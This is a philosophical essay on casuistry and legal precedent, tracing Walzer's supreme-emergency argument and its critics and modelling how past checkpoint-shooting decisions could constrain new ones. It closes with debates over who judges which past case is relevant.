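Joseph Boyle (1997), a philosopher in the Catholic natural-law tradition, objects that casuistry fails in just such situations. He describes it as a method that applies existing norms to practical cases while setting aside where morality comes from. This is highly practical when the existing norms cover the case. In an extreme situation there may be no such norm, and a casuist who has set aside the foundations of morality has nothing else to reason from. Boyle says that Walzer then resorts to consequentialism, which judges an act by whether its benefits outweigh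 its harms. He thinks this does damage beyond the emergency, because a moral principle has less authority over people once they accept that a calculation can suspend it.

The ban on attacking civilians was a norm in 1940, and Walzer never claims that it had lapsed. But Boyle is right that people had no shared norm about when to break it.

Boyle prefers the approach Alan Donagan takes in *The Theory of Morality*. Donagan derives moral rules from a single principle, that one must always respect every human being as a rational creature. The rules hold without exception, so a leader has an answer even when custom provides none. McConnell (1981), in *Moral Absolutism and the Problem of Hard Cases*, describes how Donagan handles extreme situations. Two starving seamen who killed and ate a boy adrift with them acted wrongly but deserved little blame. If potholers are about to drown because a fat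 man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, they may perhaps dynamite him, because everyone who joined the expedition can be taken to have accepted such a rule. They may not blast a way out that would kill two picnickers, who had agreed to nothing. The people of Hamburg, like the picnickers, had accepted no such rule, so on Donagan's theory the British should not have bombed them, though we might forgive the men who gave the order.

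Walzer and Donagan could therefore agree that the bombing was wrong and that those responsible for it had an excuse. They disagree about what to tell a leader who asks beforehand what to do.

McConnell doubts that Donagan's system is as secure as it looks. In one well-known example, an army captain is about to shoot twenty captives but will release nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills one of them. All twenty beg Jim to agree, but Donagan says he must refuse. McConnell wonders why the captives' explicit consent counts for less than the potholer's imagined consent. He also helps Walzer by pointing out that sometimes allowing a terrible act to prevent something worse doesn't make someone a consequentialist, since a consequentialist would require the act on every such occasion. Walzer plainly isn't a consequentialist, because he rejects the argument that bombing cities was right if it shortened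 the war and saved more lives than it took.

In *A Response* (1997), Walzer replies to his critics that theories are only frameworks for decisions, and that it is better to weigh consequences and principles in each case than to adhere to one doctrine. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, similarly defends the supreme emergency exception as narrow and consistent with Walzer's view that morality has several sources. This is a good reply to the charge that Walzer has become a consequentialist, but it doesn't show that he learned from his cases where to put the exception. McConnell says that anyone who allows exceptions to a moral rule must give a principled account of when they apply, and Walzer's is incomplete. Walzer thinks a community may do what an individual acting in self-defence may not, and admits that he isn't sure he can explain why.

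The later history supports Boyle's worry about authority. Walzer calls the British policy "the crucial precedent" for the firebombing of Tokyo and then for the atomic bombs, so an exception meant for one desperate period had spread within about three years, much as the casuists' permissions had spread from life to honour. Churchill had already used the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, when, on Walzer's account, no such emergency existed. According to Parsons and Wilson's summaries of their contributions to *Walzer and War*, Henry Shue argues that soldiers can follow exceptionless rules more reliably than subtle ones, and Jeremy Waldron thinks supreme emergency is best read as a reflection on the limits of regulating war rather than as a doctrine for conducting it.

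### Real wars and invented ones

Many philosophers of war now do without history. The "revisionists", of whom Jeff McMahan is the best known, test their principles mainly on invented cases. According to Braun's *The Historical Approach and the 'War of Ethics'*, they propose a principle that fits their considered judgments, try it on further cases, and revise the principle or the judgment when the two conflict. Braun quotes Helen Frowe, who wants the cases to be simple, so that she can isolate what affects our intuitions, and fantastic, so that they cover a wide range of situations.

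The sharpest disagreement is over whether soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill. Walzer says they do, since most are "poor sods" caught in a war they did not make. McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, rejects the traditional theory and sketches a replacement. Revisionists think that the same principles govern killing in war and outside it. Suppose a burglar shoots a householder who has drawn a gun on him. The burglar can't plead self-defence, because he created the danger by breaking in. On that view, a soldier who kills for an unjust cause is in the burglar's position. The young Austrian with the cigarette would then be a proper target only if his side was in the wrong, which Lussu could not tell by looking at him.

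Walzer complains that reality doesn't constrain the designers of such cases, and worries that they aren't thinking about war at all. Rigstad (2017), in *Putting the War Back in Just War Theory*, examines some of McMahan's examples and finds conditions that are hard to make sense of and intuitions that are uncertain and conflicting. Rigstad still allows that an imaginary case can refute an absolute claim, since one counterexample is enough. McMahan, discussing the same dispute in the ethics of torture, notes that many critics of invented examples distrust moral intuitions generally, as products of evolution and prejudice. Anyone who accepts that argument has to distrust reactions to real cases too, including Walzer's reaction to Richards in the cellar.

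Using real history doesn't guarantee Walzer's conclusions either. Braun follows the historian James Turner Johnson back to medieval and early modern writers on just war. Some of them, including Vitoria and Grotius, wanted both sides to fight under the same restraints because it was hard to tell whose cause was just, but they never thought the two sides morally equal. Braun therefore reaches McMahan's verdict without using invented cases. Walzer and McMahan differ less in practice than in theory, because McMahan accepts that the laws of war may have to go on guiding action while the deeper morality guides individual conscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war suggests that the arguments about killing may really be about method.

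Historical cases preserve details that a philosopher inventing an example would probably leave out, such as the trousers that helped stop Orwell from firing at an unaware enemy. They also record what people knew when they had to decide. But Walzer admits that he trimmed ambiguities from his cases to make them exemplary, and he tells readers who dispute the facts to treat the cases as hypothetical. He doesn't know whether the journalist he relied on for Korea was fair to the Americans. He chose cases that were already prominent, many of them from the Second World War in Europe, the first war he remembers. The memoirists had already chosen what to record, and they were men who survived and wrote well. We know about Graves's sergeant, who did fire, only from Graves.

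An invented case preserves a reason in a form anyone can check, because every reader has the same facts and can change one to see whether the verdict changes. It leaves out fear, exhaustion and the difficulty of finding out what is happening. Its author also chooses every feature, so it can't contain anything relevant that the author overlooked.

Braun thinks the two methods can't be reconciled, since each side would have to give up some of its core assumptions. Yet Walzer combines them when he discusses the bombing of Germany. He asks readers to suppose that the British could have stopped Hitler only by bombing the residential districts of French cities, and he is sure that readers would find this harder to defend. But French and German civilians had the same right not to be attacked, so a reader who objects only to bombing the French has been valuing German lives less.

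## How does a past decision constrain a new one?

Walzer's readers are free to disagree with him, so someone who thinks the American platoon in Korea was right to wait for tanks and aircraft can judge the next such case the same way. A court bound by a precedent has less freedom. Yet no two cases are identical, so it is hard to say what the court must follow. It might be a rule the earlier court laid down, the result it reached, or the way it ranked the reasons on each side.

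An invented example makes these accounts easier to compare. Suppose an army treats the findings of its boards of inquiry into checkpoint shootings as precedents. Clerks record each incident with five factors, three in favour of firing and two against:

- F1: the car is speeding towards the post
- F2: the driver has seen warnings and ignored them
- F3: someone reported a car bomb that day
- C1: children are visible in the car
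- C2: the light is poor

The army has two precedents so far. In case A, a car sped towards the post in poor light and the driver ignored warnings he had seen. The board found that the soldiers were permitted to fire because of the speed and the ignored warnings. In case B, a car sped towards the post in poor light with children visible inside, but nobody had warned the driver. The board found that firing was forbidden because of the children. In set notation, A has the factors {F1, F2, C2} and the reason {F1, F2}, while B has the factors {F1, C1, C2} and the reason {C1}. Even when the board finds that soldiers may fire, they can still hold back, as Lussu did.

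### Precedents as rules

On the most familiar account, a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does. That rule is the binding part of the judgment, which lawyers call its *ratio decidendi*. A's rule is that soldiers may fire if a car speeds towards the post and the driver has ignored warnings. B's rule is that they may not fire if children are visible.

Now a family's car speeds towards the post in poor light. The driver has seen and ignored the warnings, and there are children in the back, so the factors are {F1, F2, C1, C2}. Both rules apply. If neither has exceptions, the board must find that firing was both permitted and forbidden.

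Courts avoid such difficulties by distinguishing the new case from the earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on this, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz also set out. The later court may add conditions to the earlier rule but not remove any, and the narrower rule must still support the earlier result. The board could therefore add "unless children are visible" to A's rule, since case A involved no children, and forbid firing at the family. Or it could add "unless the driver has ignored warnings" to B's rule and permit firing. It could not add "unless the light is poor" to A's rule, because the light was also poor in case A, where the soldiers were entitled to fire.

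This keeps the rule account viable, but it makes precedents an unusual kind of rule. Rules are usually meant to treat a class of cases alike despite their differences. Distinguishing lets any later court, even one far below the court that made the rule, make an exception because of a difference.

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who defend strict rules, think Raz's limits are illusory. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, reports their argument that a judge can reword any change that breaks the limits so that it meets them. Suppose a board dislikes the decision in case A and wants to allow firing only on days with a bomb report. It can't add that condition alone, because nobody had reported a bomb in case A. But it could add "if there was a bomb report, or if the car is a green Peugeot with a broken headlamp", which describes the car in case A. The new rule would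 be narrower than the old one and still support the result in case A, but that decision would have almost no effect on later cases.

### Precedents as results

One way to prevent this is to look only at what the earlier board decided, not at what it wrote. Under this approach, called the result model, a precedent controls a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, explain that the new case must contain every factor that supported the earlier outcome and no additional factor against it. The colour of the car makes neither side's case stronger, so the board can't use the green Peugeot to avoid following A.

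Suppose a car speeds towards the post in poor light, the driver ignores the warnings, and there was a bomb report that morning. The factors are {F1, F2, F3, C2}. This case has every factor that favoured firing in case A, and the bomb report as well. The only factor against firing is the poor light, which was also present in A. If the soldiers in A were permitted to fire, these soldiers are too.

Neither precedent controls the case of the family's car, because the children are a factor against firing that was missing from A, and the ignored warnings are a factor in favour that was missing from B. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on legal reasoning, uses the term "distinctions" for differences that weaken a comparison in this way. A distinction can be a factor that helped the earlier winner and is now absent, such as a warning to the driver, or a new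 factor that helps the earlier loser, such as children in the car.

The result model ignores some of what the board recorded. Suppose a car speeds towards the post in broad daylight with children visible, so that the factors are {F1, C1}. Under this model, B does not control the case, because poor light was a further factor against firing in B. But the board in B did not rely on the light, and said that the children were reason enough not to fire.

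### Precedents as ranked reasons

The reason model makes use of what the board said. It builds on the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. Horty (2025), a philosopher at the University of Maryland, develops the model at book length in *The Logic of Precedent*. Its main definitions are short:

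- A *factor* is a feature that always favours the same side.
- A *reason* is a set of one or more factors that all favour the same side.
- A *case* consists of the set X of factors present, the outcome, and the reason R that the court gave. R contains only factors in X that favour the winning side.
- A *priority*, written U > V, means that reason U outweighs reason V. A case establishes U > V if U favours the winning side and includes all of R, and V consists of factors in X that favour the losing side.
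- A *case base* is a set of decided cases. It is *consistent* if its cases never establish both U > V and V > U.

Starting from a consistent case base, a later court may make any decision that keeps it consistent.

Case A establishes {F1, F2} > {C2}, and case B establishes {C1} > {F1}. Because U can include more than the board's stated reason, A also establishes {F1, F2, F3} > {C2}. The board must therefore permit firing in the case with the bomb report, where only the poor light counts against it. Forbidding it would mean holding that {C2} > {F1, F2, F3}, the opposite of what A established. Likewise, B requires the board to forbid firing in the daylight case with the children, because permitting it would require {F1} > {C1}.

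The board can permit or forbid firing on the family's car, but A and B limit the reasons it can give. It can forbid firing because of the children, which adds the ranking {C1} > {F1, F2} and contradicts neither earlier decision. It can't forbid firing because of the poor light alone, since speed and ignored warnings together outrank poor light under A. If it permits firing, it must rely at least partly on the ignored warnings, since the children outrank speed alone under B.

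| Factors in the new case | Strict rules | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| {F1, F2, F3, C2}: bomb report | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| {F1, C1}: children in daylight | Forbidden | Open | Forbidden |
| {F1, F2, C1, C2}: the family's car | Both permitted and forbidden | Open | Open |

The board has the same options for the family's car as it had when narrowing rules within Raz's limits. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* presents two models of precedent that look different and proves that they are equivalent. It argues that courts are better understood as building a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece than as making and changing rules.

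### What the two rulings preserve

These five factors form twenty-one combinations with at least one factor on each side. A and B settle four of them, including A and B themselves. If the board forbids firing at the family's car because of the children, or permits it because of the speed and the ignored warnings together, the number settled rises to eight. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, notes that judges become more constrained in this way as decisions accumulate, because fewer new combinations of reasons remain. A realistic list of factors would be much longer, though, and twenty factors have about a million combinations.

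The order in which cases arrive also matters. If the first board to consider a family's car permits firing because of speed and ignored warnings, it ranks those two factors above both factors against firing. Soldiers may then fire at any speeding car whose driver has ignored warnings, whoever is inside. The model ensures that later boards agree with the first, but it can't show that the first was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts consistency as a reason to treat like cases alike, but not as a reason to repeat a mistake. This seems especially clear for killing. If the soldiers in case A were wrong to fire, it would hardly be fairer to permit the shooting of a second driver.

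A and B preserve a few comparisons between named factors, but they don't give each factor a numerical weight. We can infer from A that speed and ignored warnings together outweigh poor light, but not whether speed alone would.

The model also assumes that adding a factor never weakens the side it favours, which is not always true. A bomb report normally makes it more likely that a speeding car is an attack. But if the bomb has already gone off up the road, innocent drivers will be speeding away from it, and the report may be a reason to hesitate. We could use A to settle the case with the bomb report only because we assumed that the report could not count against firing. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, has this kind of mistake in mind when he says that careful casuists must allow the same reason to play different roles in different contexts.

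Clerks also lose information when they turn an incident into factors. F1 leaves out how fast the car was going, and F2 depends on somebody's judgment, based on the evidence, that the driver saw the warnings. Rigoni describes extensions of the model that would help with both problems. Some put features such as speed on a scale. Others use layers of factors, so that a court can infer an agreement from an offer, an acceptance and a payment, and then weigh the agreement against other factors. A board could similarly record why it thought the driver had seen the warnings, perhaps because he looked up at a flare or briefly slowed down.

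These extensions preserve more of each decision, but the model doesn't specify how to extract the factors from a written judgment. Rigoni warns that researchers who code cases by hand to test such models can rig the results. A clerk who wanted to protect the soldiers could do the same by recording F2 whenever they said they had waved.

### The ambulance

Suppose an ambulance is bringing in people wounded by a car bomb. It is night, and the crew has covered the vehicle's markings. The ambulance speeds towards the post, and the driver sees the warnings but ignores them. A sentry recognises the shape of the vehicle and tells his officer. The army's list has no factor for ambulances, so the clerk records {F1, F2, F3, C2}, and under Case A the soldiers may fire.

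This answer is plainly wrong, although nobody has misapplied the model. The board in case A weighed two factors, speed and ignored warnings, against poor light. It never weighed them against the likelihood of killing wounded people and their medics. But the ambulance has the same factors on this list as the earlier car with the bomb report, so the model has to treat them alike.

Once somebody sees the need, the army can easily fix this by adding C3, "the vehicle appears to be an ambulance". The factors against firing become {C2, C3}, and case A did not establish that anything outweighs that combination, so the board may now forbid firing. Somebody also has to check the old cases, because the clerks who recorded A and B had no way to enter C3 even if it was present. This may be possible if the army kept the witnesses' statements, but if it kept only the factors, nobody can tell whether the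 car in case A also looked like an ambulance.

But allowing new factors makes precedents less binding. In the reason model, the board can't use the green Peugeot to avoid following A, but only because colour isn't a factor. If boards may add factors, one that dislikes A can look for any difference and call it a reason. Rigoni accepts that a dishonest judge could do this, but points out that a judge bound by strict rules can also cheat, by misrepresenting what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a test for honest judges who think a precedent was wrong. They may distinguish it only if the new fact gives them a better argument against the earlier result than the earlier facts alone did. The ambulance passes this test and the green car fails, but applying the test requires someone who can tell good arguments from bad ones.

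An army can therefore hold its officers closely to past decisions by fixing its list of factors, but it will then make mistakes like the one about the ambulance. Observant officers can avoid such mistakes if the list is left open, but the army has to trust them not to invent differences between cases.

In *AA-RM Wrestling*, Rigoni compares the reason model with an account by Katharina Stevens in which a judge compares the new case with the precedent directly, without a list. Stevens uses the deliberately vague word "aspect" for whatever one can say about a case, and her judge may describe the new case differently depending on the precedent. A board using this method could consider the ambulance without waiting for anyone to amend a form. But the judge can't compare all of a case's countless aspects. On Rigoni's reconstruction, she has to start with the ones that might be relevant, so somebody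 still has to think of the ambulance.

### Distinguishing and overruling

The reason model clearly separates distinguishing a precedent from overruling it. If the board forbids firing at the ambulance, it distinguishes case A, because it adds a ranking and contradicts nothing in A. Speed and ignored warnings still outweigh poor light, and soldiers who meet another car like the one in case A may still fire.

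Overruling rejects the earlier ranking. Suppose a senior board considers another incident with the factors {F1, F2, F3, C2} and forbids firing, because it thinks soldiers should never shoot at a car they can't see properly. It has ranked {C2} above {F1, F2, F3}, so its decision and A can't both remain in force. According to Rigoni, a court that distinguishes a precedent introduces a rule that trumps the old one in certain cases, while a court that overrules it replaces the old rule with a new one.

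He also explains why distinguishing a precedent can't literally change the earlier rule. If it did, a trial court that distinguished a Supreme Court decision would rewrite the Supreme Court's rule and bind the appeal courts above it. In the army, a junior board that made an exception for one checkpoint would likewise change the law for every other board.

The formal models usually begin with a consistent case base, but Di Florio and colleagues point out that real courts sometimes produce conflicting precedents. In their trade-secret example, one owner won despite having told outsiders the secret. That owner had taken steps to protect it, but others could copy the product by taking it apart. A second owner had also protected the secret and had told nobody, and the defendant had obtained it by deception, though others could again have copied the product. This owner had the stronger case but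 lost. In a third case that combines all these facts, the owner can cite the first decision and the defendant can cite the second.

Common-law courts can often resolve such a conflict by preferring the more recent decision of the higher court. Di Florio and colleagues build this into their logic by recording when each court decided a case and which other courts it can bind. In their model of the courts of England and Wales, the Supreme Court may depart from its own past decisions, but the Court of Appeal may not. They also treat decisions from the same day, or even the same week, as simultaneous if the later court could not have read the earlier decision in time. An army would need similar rules, since soldiers at a checkpoint can't follow a ruling that hasn't reached them.

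It would also have to decide what to do with overruled cases. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) models overruling as the removal of a case from the stored set. The high court can remove cases only while deciding a new one, and it removes only decisions it now disagrees with. Removal is convenient in a mathematical model, but an army that wanted to preserve judgment should keep A and mark it as overruled. Otherwise, a later board could not learn why experienced officers once thought the soldiers were right to fire, or notice if those officers had considered something the senior board missed.

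### Does casuistry have to be conservative?

Paulo argues that casuists' reasoning has much the same structure as that of courts, though casuists have no formal court system. He treats a paradigm case as the source of a tentative rule, similar to the ratio of a court decision, and applies Raz's limits to that rule.

Paulo discusses Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The Germans would kill the family if they discovered that it had helped him. The mother reluctantly decided to give him up. Then her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive, and she changed her mind. Paulo thinks she arrived at an exception to the rule against endangering one's family. It applies when someone is in danger through no fault of his own, helping him requires the family to take the risk, and they have a considerable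 chance of surviving it. She can still rely on the ordinary duty to protect her family in other cases.

Critics have called casuistry conservative because it starts from verdicts that people already accept. Paulo replies that casuists can change accepted morality because, like common-law judges, they can distinguish a paradigm when a new case differs in an important way, and can also overrule it.

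This is a good answer to that criticism, but the casuists who wrote about killing had the opposite problem. We could describe their permissions to kill for property and honour as a series of exceptions to the commandment against killing. Each exception narrowed the prohibition and left the verdict on revenge in place, so each stayed within Raz's limits. The reason model would not have ruled out these permissions either. The paradigm of self-defence establishes that a man may kill when that is the only way to save his own life. It does not establish whether he may kill to avoid a slap, so casuists who permitted this did not contradict the paradigm, though it did not require them to permit it. When Henriquez compared honour to a stolen purse, he was arguing from analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that analogies do not bind later courts as precedents do.

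Overruling is harder to transfer from courts to casuists. In a legal system, it is usually clear who has the authority to overrule whom. An individual who decides that one of his paradigms was a mistake can give it up, but if thousands of soldiers who share a case library each did that, they would no longer have the same library. The seventeenth-century casuists needed a pope to settle such questions. An army has ranks, but it would still have to decide whether its most senior officers were the best people to judge killings at a checkpoint.

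Paulo expects people to need analogies less as they collect more paradigms, because they can apply the established rules directly. Like Arras, he concedes that a casuist needs some prior idea of what is morally relevant. He suggests that people might develop the necessary imagination through moral education, personal experience or reading novels. An officer who had never served at a checkpoint could correctly apply case A to the car with the bomb report if someone had listed the relevant factors for him. With the ambulance, he would have to recognise that the sentry's remark was also relevant.

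## Who decides which past case is relevant?

An officer who realises that the sentry's remark about the ambulance matters knows something he could not have read in cases A and B. Defenders of the practice view think that every use of a case library depends on knowledge like his. Their argument has five steps:

1. No new killing is exactly like an old one, so readers who want guidance from past cases have to look for similar ones.
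2. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and unlike in countless others.
3. Similarity alone therefore can't pick out the right precedent. Readers have to know which similarities count.
4. That knowledge is not itself one of the cases.
5. A library therefore guides only readers who already have it.

The second step is hard to deny, since two checkpoint shootings might both have happened on a Tuesday, beside a river, to drivers with beards. The fourth is more doubtful, because an army could add a case in which a board ruled that the driver's beard was irrelevant. But a sentry who next faces a driver in a headscarf has to decide whether that ruling covers headscarves. A ruling about headscarves would raise the same question about the next garment, so adding cases never fully settles which features are relevant.

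People who accept this argument disagree about what the missing knowledge is, and the storage view's prospects depend on the answer. If the knowledge consists of principles, an army could write them into the library alongside the cases. If it is a community's shared outlook, the library should stay useful for as long as the community lasts. If it is a trained eye, it is much harder to store.

### Principles of relevance

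Arras thinks casuists need principles. In *Methods in Bioethics* (2017), he tests casuistry on a proposal to transplant hearts from infants with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain and soon die, into babies with fatal heart defects. Supporters compared the infants with brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Opponents compared them with fetuses that cannot survive outside the womb, because a national commission had already ruled out research that would shorten those fetuses' lives. Both precedents were accepted. To choose between them, Arras says, a casuist needs views about what death is, what makes someone a person and whether good results can justify using one human being for another's benefit.

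Killings raise the same difficulty. Suppose a sentry at a fuel depot shoots a man who is climbing the fence at night with a lighter in his hand. One line of past cases deals with thieves and another with attackers, and the board reviewing the shooting can't tell which to follow by studying either line more closely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* compares casuistry to an engine that needs a steering wheel. Jonsen came to accept something like this. In his later work, the casuist uses principles to decide what is relevant, and a paradigm is a case to which a principle applies especially clearly. Toulmin, more radically, thought principles were merely reminders of what we have already decided. Jonsen's concession is less damaging to the storage view than it might seem, because people can write principles down.

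Carson Strong, a bioethicist who defends casuistry, has a different answer to the charge that the verdict depends on which paradigm the casuist chooses. He recommends comparing a new case with two or more paradigms. In his view, four of the five main objections to casuistry fail even against Jonsen's version, which uses a single paradigm and a line of cases, and all five fail against his own. With the anencephalic infants, Strong's method would at least stop either side from winning by naming its precedent first. But somebody would still have to judge whether the infants resemble the brain-dead patient or the fetus more in the ways that matter.

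*The Return of Casuistry* concedes that whoever selects a case sets the moral agenda, and whoever selects the paradigms steers the discussion. It argues in defence that modern casuists do both in public, where anyone can object. That defence is reasonable for a hospital committee that publishes its reasoning, but weaker for an army that classifies the findings of its inquiries.

Some legal theorists think that principles alone determine which past cases are relevant. Larry Alexander, the critic of Raz's limits on distinguishing, argues that because cases have infinitely many similarities, only a rule can identify the important ones. In a California decision of 1914, for example, the court held the owner of a lift to the very high standard of care that the law already demanded of railways. A note in a law journal explained that the two are analogous because passengers in both have to trust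 the operator with their lives. A sceptic like Alexander would say that this judgment about trust decided the case, and that the analogy was only a way of presenting it. The court discussed earlier decisions at length but never gave this explanation, so readers of its opinion could not have assessed it.

If Alexander is right, an army could store its rules and keep the cases only as illustrations. It would then face all the problems with rules and exceptions that cases were supposed to ease.

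Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, doubts that anyone has a full set of such rules to store. He argues in *Realism about Precedent* that judges can often avoid a precedent without breaking any law, because the law does little to specify which similarities are relevant. Judges rely on half-formed and sometimes unconscious habits of classification, about which reasonable people differ. The reasons an earlier court gave constrain a later court only to a limited extent, since the later court can usually describe them in several ways. In case B, for example, the board forbade firing because children were visible in the car. The next car might have no children in it but a very old woman sitting in the front. The ruling covers her if the board mentioned the children because they were obviously not attackers, but not if it mentioned them because soldiers owe special care to the young, and what the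 board wrote is consistent with either reason.

### Who describes the case?

Before anyone can compare cases, somebody has to decide that an event is a case and write it up. Arras complains that the case studies of early bioethics were a few paragraphs long and presented problems as doctors and other professionals saw them. He gives as typical the case of a drug user in a Bronx hospital who has multidrug-resistant tuberculosis and keeps leaving his room to wander the corridors. The staff fear infection and want to know whether they may lock him in. Described this way, the case belongs with other conflicts between liberty and public health. But the description omits why he keeps leaving, and if he is looking for someone to treat his withdrawal symptoms, the case may belong with cases about neglect.

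Even a full description involves interpretation. Arras recalls a badly burned patient who clearly and repeatedly asked to die. Most commentators would class this as a refusal of treatment, but the legal scholar Robert Burt suggested that the patient was really asking whether the people around him still cared about him. When a driver speeds up after a warning flare, the clerk similarly has to choose between writing that the driver defied the warning and writing that he panicked.

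*Methods in Bioethics* adds that health professionals and policymakers largely decide which problems count as ethical ones. Feminist critics have complained that this kept the unequal treatment of women off the agenda, and case reports often give the senior doctor's view but not the nurses'. Libraries of cases about killing would probably be biased too, because armies and police forces investigate shootings but have much less reason to hold an inquiry when someone decides not to shoot. A library built from inquiries would therefore contain few examples of restraint, although these may be the decisions a recruit most needs to study.

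### A shared community

A board's members may agree on principles because they had the same upbringing. Kevin Wildes argues in *The Priesthood of Bioethics and the Return of Casuistry* (1993) that Jonsen and Toulmin borrowed the confessors' method without the Church that had made it work. Catholic confessors shared values, and the Church had the authority to say how to interpret a case. A secular society has neither, so Wildes expects it to produce many casuistries. His dissertation, *The View From Somewhere* (1993), goes further and calls bioethicists' claimed agreement a sham. He argues there that people can understand and accept moral judgments with real content only within a particular moral community.

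An army is more like the Church than most secular institutions are, because its members train together and a chain of command settles their disputes. But they also kill people outside that community, alongside allies who may classify cases differently. The community also changes over time. Lessius's cases survive with his reasons attached, but a modern reader may still not understand why anyone thought a slap resembled a threat to life. A historian can help by explaining what a soldier stood to lose by refusing a challenge. Footnotes can therefore convey some of a lost outlook, though the reader will understand the comparison without feeling its force.

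Strong denies that casuistry needs more uniformity than a pluralistic society has. Arras agrees up to a point. He describes a New York task force on surrogate motherhood whose members could all conclude that surrogacy contracts amounted to selling babies, even though they might have disagreed about why that was wrong. He also thinks doctors, judges, academics and campaigners have come to agree on much about the care of the dying, largely by comparing cases, but have not done so on abortion.

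Arras is less hopeful where a society's practices support conflicting principles. Walzer reads America's public medical programmes as a commitment to give everyone care according to need. Arras shares Walzer's politics but admits that an opponent could equally read the same programmes as grudging exceptions to a free market. More cases of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. A shared outlook does not guarantee good judgment either. The casuists who allowed gentlemen to kill over a slap worked within the Church, which Wildes thinks their method needs.

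### Learning to see a likeness

The legal scholars Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman take a position between Alexander and the traditional lawyers who think we simply perceive that two cases are alike. They accept that two cases can be relevantly similar only if some principle connects them, but they deny that people usually find the principle first and then apply it. The psychological research they cite suggests that people move directly from one particular to another. In their view, a trained lawyer recognizes a precedent much as someone with a trained ear hears that a note is flat, without consulting a theory of pitch.

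Their main example is the decomposing snail in the ginger beer. Few laypeople would connect it with a faulty car, but an expert in injury law would probably do so at once, because a buyer can't see a defect in the workings of a car, just as a drinker can't see into an opaque bottle. Similarly, a comparison between Nazis and the civil rights marchers of the 1960s would offend most people. A specialist in free speech finds it obvious, since officials tried to stop both groups from marching because of the marchers' views.

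Schauer and Spellman argue that the ability to recognize a relevant past case depends on knowing the subject, not on profession. They find no evidence that lawyers are better than other intelligent people at analogies in general. In one study, law school had no statistically significant effect on students' verbal reasoning, which the researchers tested partly with analogies. If Schauer and Spellman are right, a colonel who reads checkpoint cases well may be no better than anyone else at air strike cases, and a judge may be worse than a sergeant at both.

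This account raises a problem for the storage view, because if experts don't consult a principle when they see a likeness, the reasons they later write down may be guesses about their own thinking. But experts can often explain themselves afterwards. The expert on injuries can tell a student that the snail case was about defects a buyer can't discover. The legal scholar Scott Brewer treats this kind of explanation as the second stage of good analogical reasoning. After noticing a similarity, the reasoner looks for a rule that would explain it, tests the rule against the first impression and adjusts one or the other. An army could ask its boards to do the same and record the result.

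Schauer also points out that following a precedent doesn't always involve looking for similarities. If a senior board has ruled that soldiers may not fire at a car merely because it fails to stop, an officer who faces exactly that question already has his answer. The relevance argument has little force when a case library contains such a clear ruling on the question.

People trained to recognize relevant cases can also find the ones they want to find. In late sixteenth-century England, Catholics asked whether a priest could lie about who he was. English casuists found a precedent in the Gospel story of Emmaus, in which the risen Christ acts as though he means to walk on when he intends to stay with his disciples. This allowed them to distinguish pretending from lying. Only people who knew scripture well would have thought of that precedent, but they also had a strong motive for finding one.

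### What people do with the cases they know

Psychologists have tested how often people notice a useful case without help. In experiments published in 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

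Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes over them, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. Roughly three-quarters of students solved the medical problem when the experimenters suggested using the story, but only about 30 per cent did without the suggestion. In another version, students memorised three stories, only one of which was useful. Of those who were told that one of the stories might help, 92 per cent found the solution, compared with only 20 per cent of the others.

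Most of the students in the last group had the right case in memory and could presumably have applied it, but it didn't occur to them that a story about a fortress was relevant to a tumour. This is good evidence for the third step of the relevance argument. It is weaker evidence that only experienced people can use a library, because one sentence from the experimenter removed most of the difficulty. That sentence didn't say which story to use, but the students had only three to check. The same hint would not help an officer with three thousand cases and a few seconds. The students were also beginners solving a puzzle with a known answer. Moral cases rarely have one, and nobody could have told the sentry at the fuel depot which line of cases was the right one.

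Doctors who reason from cases at work seem to do so in a less orderly way than casuists recommend. Jonsen and Toulmin claimed that ordinary moral reasoning is casuistic, relying heavily on their memories of the national commission. Annette Braunack-Mayer (2001), in *Casuistry as bioethical method*, objects that the commissioners were a select group working on unusual problems. She interviewed 15 general practitioners in South Australia in 1993, usually for about an hour, and asked each to describe an ethical problem from work. Two of the recordings were too poor to use. In the other 13 interviews, the doctors told 84 further stories, between 2 and 14 each, and all but five of the stories took place in a clinic or hospital. Forty-nine illustrated a rule of thumb, 25 made a point through how things turned out, and 16 merely described the work. (A few did more than one of these.)

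One doctor, whom Braunack-Mayer calls Dr Kingsford, began with a family conflict in which he had given the police an honest statement. He then said that honesty has limits, and that he would never tell a patient how many months she had left. A hospital had told one of his patients with lung cancer just that, and had not bothered to give her another appointment. Two and a half years later she was still alive, and had spent much of that time frightened. The word "honesty" connected a police statement with a prognosis, though the two situations look quite different. A case library could use the same label to retrieve both stories, but a reader would have to work out from them that honesty required plain speaking in one and restraint in the other.

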